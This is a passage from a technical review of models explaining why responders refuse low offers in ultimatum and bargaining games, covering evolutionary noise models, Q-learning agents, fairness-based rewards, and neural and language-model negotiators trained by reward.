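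They also calculated which strategy is most common when selection is extremely weak. If mutations are rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so a strategy succeeds by doing well against a single random rival. A player who both offers and demands x, where x is below one half, earns more than a rival who offers and demands slightly less. The rival accepts the player's offer, so the player earns 1 − x and the rival x. The player refuses the rival's offer, so neither earns anything from it, and the player finishes 1 − 2x ahead.

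A larger x beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. Averaged over all possible rivals, the calculation gives such a strategy a score of ½ + 2x − 3x², which is highest at x = 1/3. This takes into account how each strategy does against itself as well as against the rival. With more frequent mutation, a player faces many strategies at once and has more reason to offer extra and refuse less. When Nu is above 1, where N is the population size, the most common strategy is

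p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and q = 1/(2 + Nu)

For example, with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.1, Nu is 10, so the most common strategy offers 46% and accepts anything above about 8%.

In a contest between two strategies, refusing a low offer resembles spite, since the proposer loses more than the responder. But Huck and Oechssler calculate that rivalry alone justifies refusing only offers below 1/N of the sum, where N is the number of players. That limit is 20% among five players but only 1% among 100, and Rand and colleagues report thresholds far above it. Such thresholds can survive in a larger population because many players share them and together make low offers unprofitable, which one spiteful player could not do.

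Rand and colleagues then tested two predictions on 140 online participants, who played for $0.40. If weak selection raises both offers and thresholds, people who find it hard to tell who around them is successful should offer and demand more. If frequent mutation raises offers but not thresholds, people who consider first impressions unreliable should offer more without demanding more. Both predictions held, but these are correlations with answers to two survey questions, which are distant proxies for selection strength (w) and mutation rate (u). Someone might be unsure who is successful and also dislike low offers for reasons unrelated to evolution.

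### How random mutants raise thresholds

Akdeniz and van Veelen reran both evolutionary models and found that high thresholds came mainly from the way mutants arise, rather than from unequal losses from errors. In both models, a mutant's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the full range, so it averages 50%. Selection pulls thresholds towards zero, but if everyone in the population has a threshold of 10%, 90% of mutants have a higher one. Mutation therefore pushes thresholds up regardless of how much a responder loses by refusing.

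They replaced these global mutations with local ones, in which a mutant's offer or threshold is a random amount, up to 0.1, above or below its parent's. Such changes are as likely to lower a threshold as to raise it, except near the ends of the range. Average offers and thresholds fell considerably. They could reach the levels seen in experiments only with w at 0.1 and very high mutation rates. With w at 1 or 10, they fell short even when every offspring was a mutant.

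Unequal costs still had an effect. Under strong selection and frequent local mutation, proposers offered visibly more than the average threshold, as expected if they were guarding against responders with unusually high thresholds. Global mutation produced almost no gap. Rand and colleagues had also tested mutants that resembled their parents, and reported that offers still exceeded thresholds and thresholds still exceeded zero. The two findings are compatible because Akdeniz and van Veelen mainly dispute the size of the effect.

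The criticism applies to Gale and colleagues' model even though its noise can be tiny. When nearly everyone offers 9, responders with any threshold up to 9 earn almost the same, so a small but steady inflow of random thresholds can determine which ones are common. With local mutation, Akdeniz and van Veelen needed much higher mutation rates to get the same average offers. Gale and colleagues had warned that the result depends on which thresholds noisy responders adopt.

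The bias is an arbitrary explanation of human behaviour, because nothing suggests that people's errors are spread evenly between demanding nothing and demanding everything. It may be real in a computer program, though. If a programmer makes an agent explore by choosing thresholds at random from the full range, that method can cause refusals. Having the agent explore by small adjustments instead would show how much of its toughness comes from sampling the full range.

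Matching the average found in a laboratory is poor evidence for a weak-selection model, because a modeller can obtain any average between near zero and one half by adjusting the selection strength, w. When w is zero, payoffs have no effect, and average offers and thresholds are both one half because that is the middle of the range. When selection is strong, both are near zero.

Other features of weak selection do not match laboratory results. In a run with w and u both at 0.001, almost all players had the same strategy at any given moment, but that strategy drifted across nearly the whole range over time. If different human populations resemble different moments in such a run, people within a society should behave almost identically and societies should differ enormously. Experiments find much more variation within populations than this, and much less between them. Offers and thresholds in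 the run also moved almost independently, so the average offer was below the average threshold nearly half the time, whereas in real societies offers tend to follow what responders will accept.

### The distribution that noise predicts

Akdeniz and van Veelen's most general objection applies whatever the source of the noise. They use the quantal response equilibrium, a version of the Nash equilibrium in which players choose better-paying strategies more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. A parameter λ, which they treat as a measure of rationality, sets how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. Several kinds of noisy learning lead to a quantal response equilibrium, so it can represent people who care only about money but are unsure how to earn the most.

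If such a responder decides separately about each offer, the chance of accepting a share s is

P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−λs))

If people refused offers only out of confusion, they would accept an offer of zero half the time, since they have no reason to prefer either answer, and they would accept every positive offer more than half the time. Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this on 1,496 responses to actual offers, leaving out the highest stakes. In the curve that best fits the data, an offer of zero has a 26% chance of acceptance, and the chance reaches 50% only when the offer is about 14% of the sum. People refuse positive offers below that level more often than they accept them, which confusion alone cannot explain.

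If responders instead choose a threshold in advance, the quantal response equilibrium predicts that zero is the most common threshold and that higher ones are steadily rarer, as expected of errors that cost little. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies of people, with about 2,500 observations in total, and did not find this pattern. Changing λ does not remove the mismatch, because the predicted frequencies decline at every positive value of λ.

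Akdeniz and van Veelen extend the conclusion to all evolutionary models in which noise introduces tough responders and selection only works against them. Rand and colleagues' calculation that the most common strategy offers and demands one third is consistent with this, because it ranks combinations of an offer and a threshold. Summing their weak-selection formula over all possible offers shows that the frequency of a threshold q increases with 1 − 3q², so the most common threshold is q = 0. A threshold of one third is especially common among players who also offer one third, but not in the population as a whole.

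Noise also explains little outside the ultimatum game. In a trust game, one player can send money and the other can repay it. People often do both, but Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that selfish behaviour in this game is very stable even with noise. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, both players face the same costs, so an explanation that depends on unequal costs does not apply. Anyone who attributes refusals to errors that cost little therefore needs another explanation for human generosity in these games.

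### Letting toughness pay

Akdeniz and van Veelen explain thresholds well above zero by returning to the idea that a tough responder may receive better offers, which they describe as commitment. Each refusal still costs the responder money, but being the kind of player who will refuse can be profitable if proposers recognise it. Their revised version of Nowak and colleagues' model assumes that a proposer knows the responder's threshold with probability s, without specifying how.

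Each player inherits three numbers: a threshold, an offer for responders whose threshold they do not know, and the highest threshold they will match when they do know it. All three change through local mutation. An informed proposer can offer a tough responder more than the usual amount, which the original model did not allow. When s is zero, the model reduces to the local-mutation version of Rand and colleagues' model, so the simulations show what recognition adds to the effect of unequal costs.

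With w = 1 and a mutation rate of 0.01, average thresholds rose as s increased. Offers to unknown responders also rose, because proposers without information still risked a refusal. Up to s = 0.7, these offers always stayed above the average threshold. From about s = 0.8, they sometimes fell below it, because proposers used them so rarely that selection had little effect on them.

A rival explanation is that people evolved inequity aversion in other games and carry it into the ultimatum game. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that most models of those other games produce altruism or spite instead. They also cite experiments in which refusals depended on whether a person or a computer made the offer, and on what else the proposer could have offered. A dislike of unequal payoffs alone would not produce these differences, but commitment would if responders direct their refusals at proposers who are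 responsible for an unfair offer.

The revised model does not make the prediction on which the noise models fail, because a higher threshold can earn more than a lower one. In the published version of their work, Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the laboratory data do not rule out commitment, which is a much weaker claim than that the model fits the data. Raising s from 0 to 1 moves the average threshold from near the bottom of the range to near the top, so a modeller could match a laboratory average by adjusting s, as with w.

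Independent evidence about s would make a better test. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which people used facial cues to predict, with some success, who would refuse, which suggests that s can be above zero even without a public record. But they acknowledge that s should itself evolve, since tough responders, unlike tolerant ones, want proposers to recognise them. The model also allows thresholds above one half, which are rare in people. They suggest these are rare because proposers can commit themselves more easily than responders can, but the model does not include this difference.

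## Q-learning responders that refuse in order to raise later offers

In the models of Gale and colleagues and of Roth and Erev, refusing can only lose a responder money. A learner that also counts future reward can learn to refuse low offers if it meets the same proposer repeatedly, because refusing one may bring higher offers in all later rounds.

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates such learners using Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. Each agent is rewarded only for its own payoff, yet under some settings the agents nearly always end up splitting the sum evenly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of long-run reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. However, whether the agents learn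 to split evenly depends on what the proposer can see.

### How a refusal that earns nothing can gain value

A Q-learning agent stores its estimates in a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Suppose that in state s the agent takes action a, receives a payoff π and finds itself in state s′. It then replaces its old estimate, Q(s, a), with

(1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

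The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, so the square brackets contain the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the agent's highest current estimate for that state. The learning rate η, which Zheng and colleagues write as α, sets how far each round moves the estimate. The old estimate has a weight of nine tenths in the update when η = 0.1, but only one tenth when η = 0.9. The discount factor γ has the same meaning as in alternating-offers bargaining.

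With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, receiving 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, and receiving 0.5 is worth 5. Take a responder with learning rate η = 0.1 that values accepting low offers at 3 and refusing them at 2. By chance it refuses one and earns nothing, but then expects 0.5 in every later round. Its estimate for refusing rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. After five such refusals the estimate passes 3, and the responder comes to prefer refusing. Refusals cannot produce this change in Roth and Erev's model, because they add nothing to any propensity.

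### Two players, three offers and three thresholds

In the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, two players divide a sum of 1 each round and then swap roles. Each player has one Q-table for proposing and another for responding. The proposer offers a low share l, an even share m or a high share h, usually 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. At the same time, the responder picks one of these amounts as its acceptance threshold. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, so each table has nine rows.

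Players choose the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, usually 1%, they pick an action at random. All estimates start as random numbers between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 100 million rounds, recorded the next 1,000, and averaged the results over 100 pairs for each setting.

Even splits were the most common outcome when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. The table shows typical results for the four combinations of the lowest and highest values of these two parameters, with agents choosing at random 10% of the time.

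| Learning rate η | Discount factor γ | Where play settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | mostly even splits, otherwise low ones |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | low offers and low thresholds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | a shifting mix of even splits, low splits, and even offers to responders who would accept less |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | low thresholds and almost random offers |

When γ is 0.1, a responder that refuses 0.3 loses it at once and gives hardly any weight to the better offers that might follow, so it learns to accept. When γ and η are both high, the proposer overreacts to single rounds. With γ at 0.9, a proposer that has long kept 0.7 a round values low offers at 7. If the responder refuses one, a proposer with η = 0.9 lowers that estimate to 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 5) = 4.75, below the 5 it expects from offering half. It then offers half even if the responder refused only by chance. Zheng and colleagues derive the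 learning rate above which one refusal is enough to cause this switch, 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ), which is 0.8 when γ is 0.9. In their simulations with both parameters at 0.9, proposers followed a low split with an offer of half 47% of the time, although the responder was still willing to take less.

Play was also less fair when the low offer, l, was larger. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, nearly all play was fair when l was 0.1, about 80% when l was 0.25, and about half when l was 0.45. The size of the high offer made little difference, and players chose it less than 5% of the time, whether as an offer or as a threshold.

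Zheng and colleagues compare these results with human behaviour and write that offers below 20% face an 80% chance of rejection. That figure comes from the share of responders whose threshold is above the low offer, but these responders seldom receive such offers. Once play has settled, almost every deal succeeds, as in Nowak and colleagues' simulation.

### How a pair reaches an even or a low split

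At the start, every offer and threshold is about equally common, so learning first favors the ones with the highest average payoffs. Against random thresholds, an offer of 0.3 is accepted a third of the time and earns the proposer 0.23 a round on average. An offer of 0.5 is accepted two thirds of the time and earns 0.33, while 0.8 is always accepted but earns only 0.2. For responders, a threshold of 0.3 earns 0.53 on average, 0.5 earns 0.43 and 0.8 earns 0.27.

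The threshold of 0.8 therefore disappears first. High offers disappear next, because proposers no longer gain anything by making them. An offer of 0.3 to a responder who demands half cannot last either, because the responder gets nothing. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every deal succeeds and three combinations remain: an even offer with an even threshold, a low offer with a low threshold, and an even offer with a low threshold.

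The last of these breaks down over the following millions of rounds. A responder that is offered 0.5 earns the same whether its threshold is 0.5 or 0.3, so it has no immediate reason to raise a low threshold. The proposer eventually tries 0.3, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps offering it. The responder can now gain by raising its threshold. If it demands 0.5 and the proposer agrees, both keep earning 0.5 and the even split persists. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3, the responder earns nothing and goes back to accepting 0.3.

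Pairs also move from the even split to the low offer, though less often. A responder in an even split can switch to the low threshold without losing anything at first, and the proposer then takes advantage by offering less. Pairs move between the two outcomes early in learning, but later their estimates are so well established that an occasional random action no longer moves them. The refusals that matter most happen while the players are still learning, and almost none of them occur after 100 million rounds.

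### How many refusals are worth making

A simplified version of the game shows why the low offer has this effect. Suppose the roles are fixed and the responder can either accept l in every round or refuse k times, after which the proposer offers m forever. Accepting is worth l/(1 − γ). Refusing is worth nothing for k rounds and then m/(1 − γ), discounted by γ^k. Refusing is better when

γ^k > l/m

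With γ = 0.9, l = 0.3 and m = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.6. Four refusals are worthwhile because the left-hand side is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, but a fifth is not because it lowers the left-hand side to 0.590. The next table compares other low offers with the simulated results.

| Low offer l | l/m | Most refusals that pay | Fair play in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 15 | nearly all |
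| 0.25 | 0.5 | 6 | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | none (one breaks even) | about half |

The calculation gets the direction right, since a responder with little to lose can hold out for longer, which gives the proposer more time to learn. It also roughly estimates how patient a responder has to be. At l = 0.3, a single refusal is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.6, and in the simulations, even and low splits were about equally common at γ = 0.6 with a learning rate of 0.12. At l = 0.4, γ must be above 0.8, and Zheng and colleagues found that fair play then needed a higher discount factor and a lower learning rate.

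It does not explain the bottom row, where half of play is fair even though refusing gains nothing. Some pairs presumably never go through a low split. Offering half is the proposer's best choice against random thresholds, so a pair can reach the even split early and stay there.

The calculation leaves out other features. A real learner has no advance information about how many refusals it will take to raise the offer, or whether the proposer will raise it at all. The players also swap roles in the main simulations, but this seems to matter little, since Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern when they fixed the roles or assigned them at random.

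### What the proposer has to see

Two conditions built into the simulation weaken the claim that no outside factor is needed. The same two players meet for 100 million rounds, and the proposer sees the responder's last threshold as part of the state, even when the responder accepted the offer. The proposer therefore learns whether a responder who accepted $5 out of $10 would also have taken $3, which a person's acceptance would not reveal.

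Together these conditions let a responder build a reputation for toughness with its own proposer. In Nowak and colleagues' model, proposers have information about what a responder has accepted from others, while here the proposer observes what the responder just demanded of it. The proposer's table has separate rows for "I offered 0.3 and the responder demanded 0.3" and "I offered 0.3 and the responder demanded 0.5", so it can learn to repeat the low offer in the first case and raise it in the second. Proposers largely did this, and with η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, more than 70% of the rounds after a refusal of this kind were even splits.

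A later study by some of the same researchers, *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens without this information. It used the same offers, learning rate and discount factor, with fixed roles. In runs where payoffs were the only goal, about 85% of play was fair when both players saw the full state. When the proposer saw only its own last offer and the responder still saw the full state, both players settled on the low split almost every time.

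Some arithmetic suggests why. A proposer whose state is only its own last offer uses the same Q-table row after every offer of 0.3, whatever the responder demanded. If it values another low offer at 7, each refusal lowers that estimate by 1% when η is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, because the update still includes the high value estimated for the next low offer. It takes 34 consecutive refusals to bring the estimate below 5, the value of offering half, but refusing benefits the responder only if four or fewer are enough. A proposer that has not yet learned to value low offers so highly would give way sooner, but the responder's position is much weaker.

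This is strong evidence that self-interested learning is not sufficient without the right information, but it doesn't show exactly which information the proposer needs. The shortened state omits the responder's threshold and also whether the responder accepted the last offer, which any human proposer would remember. Giving the proposer its last offer and the reply, but not the threshold, would test whether it needs the threshold too.

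Zheng and colleagues are right in the narrower sense that many of their players learn to divide the sum evenly without copying successful neighbours or caring about equality. But their explanation depends on the same players meeting repeatedly, so it cannot directly account for people who refuse a stranger's offer in a single anonymous game.

### Learners in larger populations

Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 players in a row, where each played with its two nearest neighbours. More than 80% of choices were eventually fair. Every player kept separate tables for each neighbour, so the row amounts to a chain of two-player relationships, each with its own memory. The result therefore does not show whether refusals would persist among players who keep changing partners.

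*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, describes a 2025 study by B. Wu and colleagues that used a two-dimensional grid. Each Q-learning agent decides whether to raise, lower or keep its current offer and threshold, rather than choosing among fixed amounts. Two parameters control the size of these adjustments, and fairness increased when they were unequal. The learners reached fairer outcomes than players who imitated others, and again did best with a low learning rate and a high discount factor.

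The review by Zheng and colleagues repeats the claim that fairness needs no outside factor. It also calls the choice of state central to reinforcement learning and warns that many modellers give too little thought to what real people would know. Behavioural experiments have so far given the approach little direct support, and the review concedes that other models of learning may reproduce the same human data.

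Partners change more freely in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014), whose agents have no memory of past rounds and no discount factor. Each agent has one number between 0 and 10, which is both the offer it makes and the lowest offer it will accept. It adjusts this number by comparing the payoffs from its current value and a random variation. The agents are linked in a network, and each plays about 3,000 games with its neighbours. When all the agents were learners, their numbers fell to about 0.01.

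This is weak evidence that learners must consider the future before they will refuse. When both values an agent tries lead to failed deals, the learning rule makes a responder lower its threshold and a proposer raise its offer, so such failures cannot lead a responder to hold out for more. De Jong and colleagues attribute the collapse to their learning method, which moves strategies down more easily than up.

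They then added some agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less, as stand-ins for people. In a population of 50 with 30% of these fixed agents, the average strategy was 2.87. It rose to 4.45 when a responder could cut its link to a proposer that made low offers and connect to one of that proposer's neighbours instead. Switching partners can therefore partly replace refusal as a way to raise offers, though the learners took their standard of fairness from the fixed agents rather than developing it themselves.

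Reputation made no significant difference in this study. This need not contradict Nowak and colleagues, because the reports that circulated were about what proposers had offered, so agents did not learn which responders were tough. Agents used the reports to choose partners, but the reports were of little help because, in a population of 50, only about a quarter of those an agent received concerned one of its neighbours.

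### Agents with fairness in the reward

An agent's reward function can make refusing a low offer worthwhile even without any benefit in later rounds. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, did this with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, setting the dislike of being behind (α) to 0.6 and the dislike of being ahead to 0.3. These responders refuse offers below α/(1 + 2α) of the total, which is 27.3 out of 100 units. A proposer that learned how much to keep left them 27.7 on average over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds.

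When the researchers took away the responder's right to refuse, the proposer kept everything. With refusal still impossible, raising the proposer's dislike of being ahead to 0.7 made it give away half. Both results agree with Fehr and Schmidt's predictions, but only the proposer was learning. The responder followed a fixed rule, refusing whenever its utility would be negative. The experiment therefore shows that a proposer can learn to find a responder's threshold, but not how a responder might acquire one.

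In the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues, both players learn. Each keeps one table for payoffs and another for a fairness reward r, which both receive whenever their payoffs are equal. They choose actions by a weighted sum of the two tables:

(1 − ω) × payoff estimate + ω × fairness estimate

The weight ω runs from 0 (only payoffs count) to 1 (only fairness counts). As ω rose, proposers offered an even split more often, until they almost always did. Responders' thresholds changed less steadily. With r = 0.2, most responders demanded half at ω = 0.2, most would accept 0.3 at ω = 0.5, and demanding half was again more common at ω = 0.8. Close to ω = 1, all three thresholds were about equally frequent.

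A comparison of rewards explains why responders in the middle range accept low offers, without the forgiveness that Zhang and colleagues attribute to them. At low ω, a responder needs the higher threshold to stop the proposer from cutting its offer. In the middle range, the proposer offers half because of its own fairness reward, so the responder gets a low offer only when the proposer chooses at random. Accepting that offer adds 0.3(1 − ω) to the responder's weighted reward. Refusing it adds 0.2ω, because both players get zero, which counts as equal. Ignoring later rounds, accepting is better when ω is below 0.6, and this cutoff separates the simulated results at 0.5 from those at 0.8.

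The behaviour near ω = 1 also arises because a failed deal, which gives both players zero, earns the same fairness reward as an even split of 0.5 each. A responder rewarded only for fairness therefore loses nothing by refusing an even split. Fehr and Schmidt's function avoids this problem because it always counts the responder's own payoff as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the fairness reward again in the version where the proposer knows only its own last offer. They gave the reward to the responder alone, so the proposer still maximised only its own payoff. As ω and r increased, play moved from almost entirely low splits to almost entirely even ones. A payoff-maximising responder would lose too much by refusing for as long as such a proposer takes to learn. Once refusing a low offer brings a large enough reward of its own, the responder can keep refusing until the proposer raises its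 offer.

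## Neural and language agents trained by reward to bargain

In the Q-learning simulations, a responder that refused an offer earned nothing that round and could make up the loss only in later rounds. A responder that can make a counteroffer may get a better deal within the same negotiation by refusing. Researchers have trained neural networks and language models to bargain with counteroffers, rewarding them mainly for the terms they obtain.

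Most of these agents can turn down an offer either by rejecting it, which lets the talks continue, or by quitting, which ends them without a deal. Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game is like quitting. Rejecting an offer hurts the agent only if it delays the payoff or makes the talks more likely to fail.

### Separate networks for accepting and offering

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) studies two players who divide three goods within 20 rounds. One values the goods at 1, 2 and 3 points, and the other at 3, 2 and 1. Splitting every good evenly would give each player 3 points, but each would get 4 if both took their favourite and split the good they both value at 2.

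An offer can be any combination of fractions, so a Q-table with a row for each would be impossibly large. Chang used neural networks, which calculate an output from numerical inputs and can produce one even for offers that were not in their training. One network took the opponent's offer and the round number and gave a probability of accepting. If the agent rejected the offer, a second network used the same inputs to choose a counteroffer. Training made actions more likely when they led to higher rewards.

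The agent earned the value of its share if it made a deal, and −1 if it reached the deadline without one. Failing to agree was therefore worse than in the ultimatum game, and even a deal that gave the agent nothing was better than no deal.

Chang first trained the networks against programmed opponents that conceded as time passed, whatever the agent did. Suppose such an opponent's offer grows steadily from nothing to everything over 20 rounds, while the value of any deal shrinks by 15% a round. Accepting in round t is then worth (t/20) × 0.85^t of the total, which is highest at t = 6. A selfish agent should therefore reject the first five offers, even though rejecting them doesn't affect the opponent. When deals kept their full value, the network learned to wait longer and longer until it reached the deadline and received −1.

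The next experiments used self-play, in which both players learn. In a simplified version, a player could offer the other 50% or 10% of a sum that shrank by 10% each round. During training, the second player's earnings rose and the first player's fell. Chang infers that the second player learned to reject the opening offer and the first learned to accept the reply. Self-interest is enough to explain this, since accepting the low offer earns 0.1, while rejecting it and then agreeing on an even split earns 0.45.

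With all three goods, the accepting side at first accepted almost any offer. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let negotiations run to the deadline, and both sides' rewards dropped to −1. The offering side then became more generous. Chang calls the failed deals a non-credible threat and likens them to the effect of reputation in Nowak and colleagues' model.

The comparison is loose, because Chang's networks had no record of past behaviour to read. The offering network could learn from failed deals only because it kept training with the same partner. The accepting network was also rewarded for each negotiation separately, so it had no incentive to lose one to do better in the next. Its failures may simply have repeated the earlier mistake of waiting for a better offer until time ran out.

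### Training a language model to buy cheaply

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour agreeable behaviour. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces these ratings with a reward that a program calculates from an objective outcome, such as the agreed price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a buyer with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The seller was a copy of the same model, Qwen3, that stayed fixed during training.

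They took 930 products from a record of Amazon prices, using 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. The buyer speaks first, and each side can send up to six messages. Each message contains reasoning hidden from the other side, a short public statement, and a formal action such as proposing a price, rejecting, accepting or quitting. A program blocks any sale below cost, because otherwise the buyer might learn to exploit the seller's mistakes instead of bargaining.

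If the budget is B, the cost is C and the two sides agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P)/|B − C|

The program limits the result to between −1 and 1. If there is no deal, the reward is 0. A buyer that proposes a price above its budget or breaks the message format receives −1, and the negotiation ends.

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so the buyer could gain at most $32.76. Before training, the buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered its entire $56 and admitted that this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and they settled on $30. That was $26 under the buyer's budget, for a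 reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79.

Both sides gained from rejecting offers here. The seller turned down $25, which was above its cost, and got $30. The buyer turned down $35, which would have earned it a reward of 0.64. If the only possible outcomes were a deal at $30 and no deal, rejecting $35 was worthwhile for the buyer as long as the chance of getting $30 was above 21/26, or about 81%. Rejecting an offer risks losing the deal, but delay does not reduce the reward.

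Sometimes no profitable deal exists, as when the buyer's budget is $40 and the seller's cost is $50. The seller cannot accept less than $50, and at that price the buyer's reward would be (40 − 50)/10 = −1. Higher prices also earn −1, because the reward is not allowed to fall further. Quitting and running out of messages both earn 0, so the buyer has a reason to avoid a deal but no reason to leave quickly. In such cases, the average reward rose from −0.438 to nearly 0 during training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as learning to walk away.

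A buyer that walks away from an impossible deal gives up nothing, unlike a player who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game. When the budget is above the cost, any price within the budget earns the buyer a reward of at least 0. A buyer that had learned to maximise this reward perfectly would therefore accept $55 for the cologne if neither side could send another message. Refusing would be a mistake or a habit carried over from earlier in the negotiation.

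### Deadlock during training

In each iteration of training, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. The learning algorithm compared the eight rewards for each product with their average and made the buyer's choices in the above-average negotiations more likely. The buyer negotiated about 31,000 times over 60 iterations.

Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's development into four phases. At first, the buyer opened close to its budget. Its opening offers fell quickly over the first 12 iterations because lower opening offers brought lower prices. It also almost immediately stopped proposing prices above its budget.

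Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers became so low that negotiations often deadlocked. The seller kept rejecting its offers, conversations grew longer, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. A buyer that opens at $10 for the cologne has to more than double its offer before the seller is allowed to accept.

This problem is hard to detect from average reward. A buyer that always makes a deal worth 0.4 has the same average as one that makes a deal worth 0.8 half the time. The comparison within each group of eight can also favour extreme offers. If one negotiation earns 0.8 and the other seven fail, the average is 0.1. The success is 0.7 above the average and each failure is only 0.1 below it, so training strongly reinforces everything the buyer did in the successful negotiation, including its extreme opening. The plateau in average reward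 that Liu and colleagues observed is consistent with a few very good deals offsetting many zeros.

From iteration 20 to 30, opening offers rose slightly and deals became more common again. If moderate openings lead to deals while extreme ones on the same product mostly fail, the comparison starts to favour moderate openings. From iteration 30 to 60, opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

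Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, with the buyer having learned to talk the seller down over several messages. Their measurements do not separate persuasion from better-timed concessions. In the cologne example, the buyer raised its offer from $10 to $25 to $30, and those increases might have been enough without the talk. An experimenter could test this by keeping the buyer's prices and replacing its statements with neutral ones.

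*Learning to Sell* (2026) reports a similar dip in deals for a model trained to sell several products. During the first 20 training steps, the seller began rejecting opening offers that left it little profit, and made fewer deals. The deal rate recovered once the seller learned to make effective counteroffers. In both cases, the agent seems to have learned to refuse poor offers before it learned how to reach a deal after refusing.

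### How much the trained buyer gained

The table compares buyers on the 128 test products, with four negotiations per product. The last column shows the buyer's share of the difference between budget and cost in completed deals.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
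| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 92% | 33% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 completed the same proportion of deals, but the trained buyer got nearly twice as much from them. It had learned more than the habits of one particular seller, because it also did well against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it had not been trained against. There it reached fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer (75% compared with 91%) but earned a higher average reward (0.41 compared with 0.18).

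Liu and colleagues also tested a stubborn seller by instructing the model to refuse almost every offer. The seller's average earnings can be estimated from their results by subtracting the buyer's average reward from the deal rate, because the two shares of a completed deal add up to 1. Against the trained buyer, the ordinary seller earned about 0.92 − 0.77 = 0.15. The stubborn seller made a deal only 40% of the time, but the buyer's average reward fell to 0.12, so the seller earned about 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28.

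Against GPT-5.4, the ordinary seller earned about 0.52, but the stubborn one made a deal in less than 7% of negotiations and so could not have averaged more than 0.07. Whether refusing helps within a negotiation depends on how much the other side will concede before the messages run out.

### Holding out for a richer buyer

A seller with several possible customers has another reason to refuse. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller of the same size to bargain with three buyers at once. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from the earlier study, and none could see the others' conversations. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it could not send three to each.

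One buyer had a budget of 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the third 100% to 115%. All three opened with bids of 25% to 30%, so the seller could learn little from the first bids about who could pay most. The seller's reward was its profit as a fraction of the profit at list price, capped at 1. It earned 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost.

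Under these rules, it can make sense for a seller to reject a profitable bid even if that buyer never raises it. Suppose the list price is $100, the cost is $50, and one buyer bids $70. Accepting earns 0.4. A richer buyer might pay $85, which would earn 0.7. If the seller would otherwise sell nothing, it should reject the $70 bid when the chance of the $85 sale is above 4/7, or about 57%.

The reward for failing to reach a deal affects this choice. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes sellers that receive a fixed penalty when they fail to reach one. If the penalty were 0.5 in the example above, the seller would need a 75% chance of the better sale to justify holding out. A designer can therefore make an agent refuse more or less often by changing the reward for no deal, without giving it any view about fairness.

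In the multi-buyer study, the seller spent its first 12 training steps learning not to sell below cost. It then learned to close more deals, raising the deal rate from about 46% to 62% by step 30. After that, it started to hold out for high prices and identify the richest buyer. Unlike the earlier buyer, it had no deadlock phase, so this kind of training does not always produce one.

In the transcripts for one product, with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, the untrained seller talked to a single buyer and accepted $19. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the list price, then concentrated on one whose bids rose from $10.45 to $18 and then $32.50. Its reward was 0.85, compared with 0.02 before training. Across the test products, 99.5% of the trained seller's deals were with the richest buyer.

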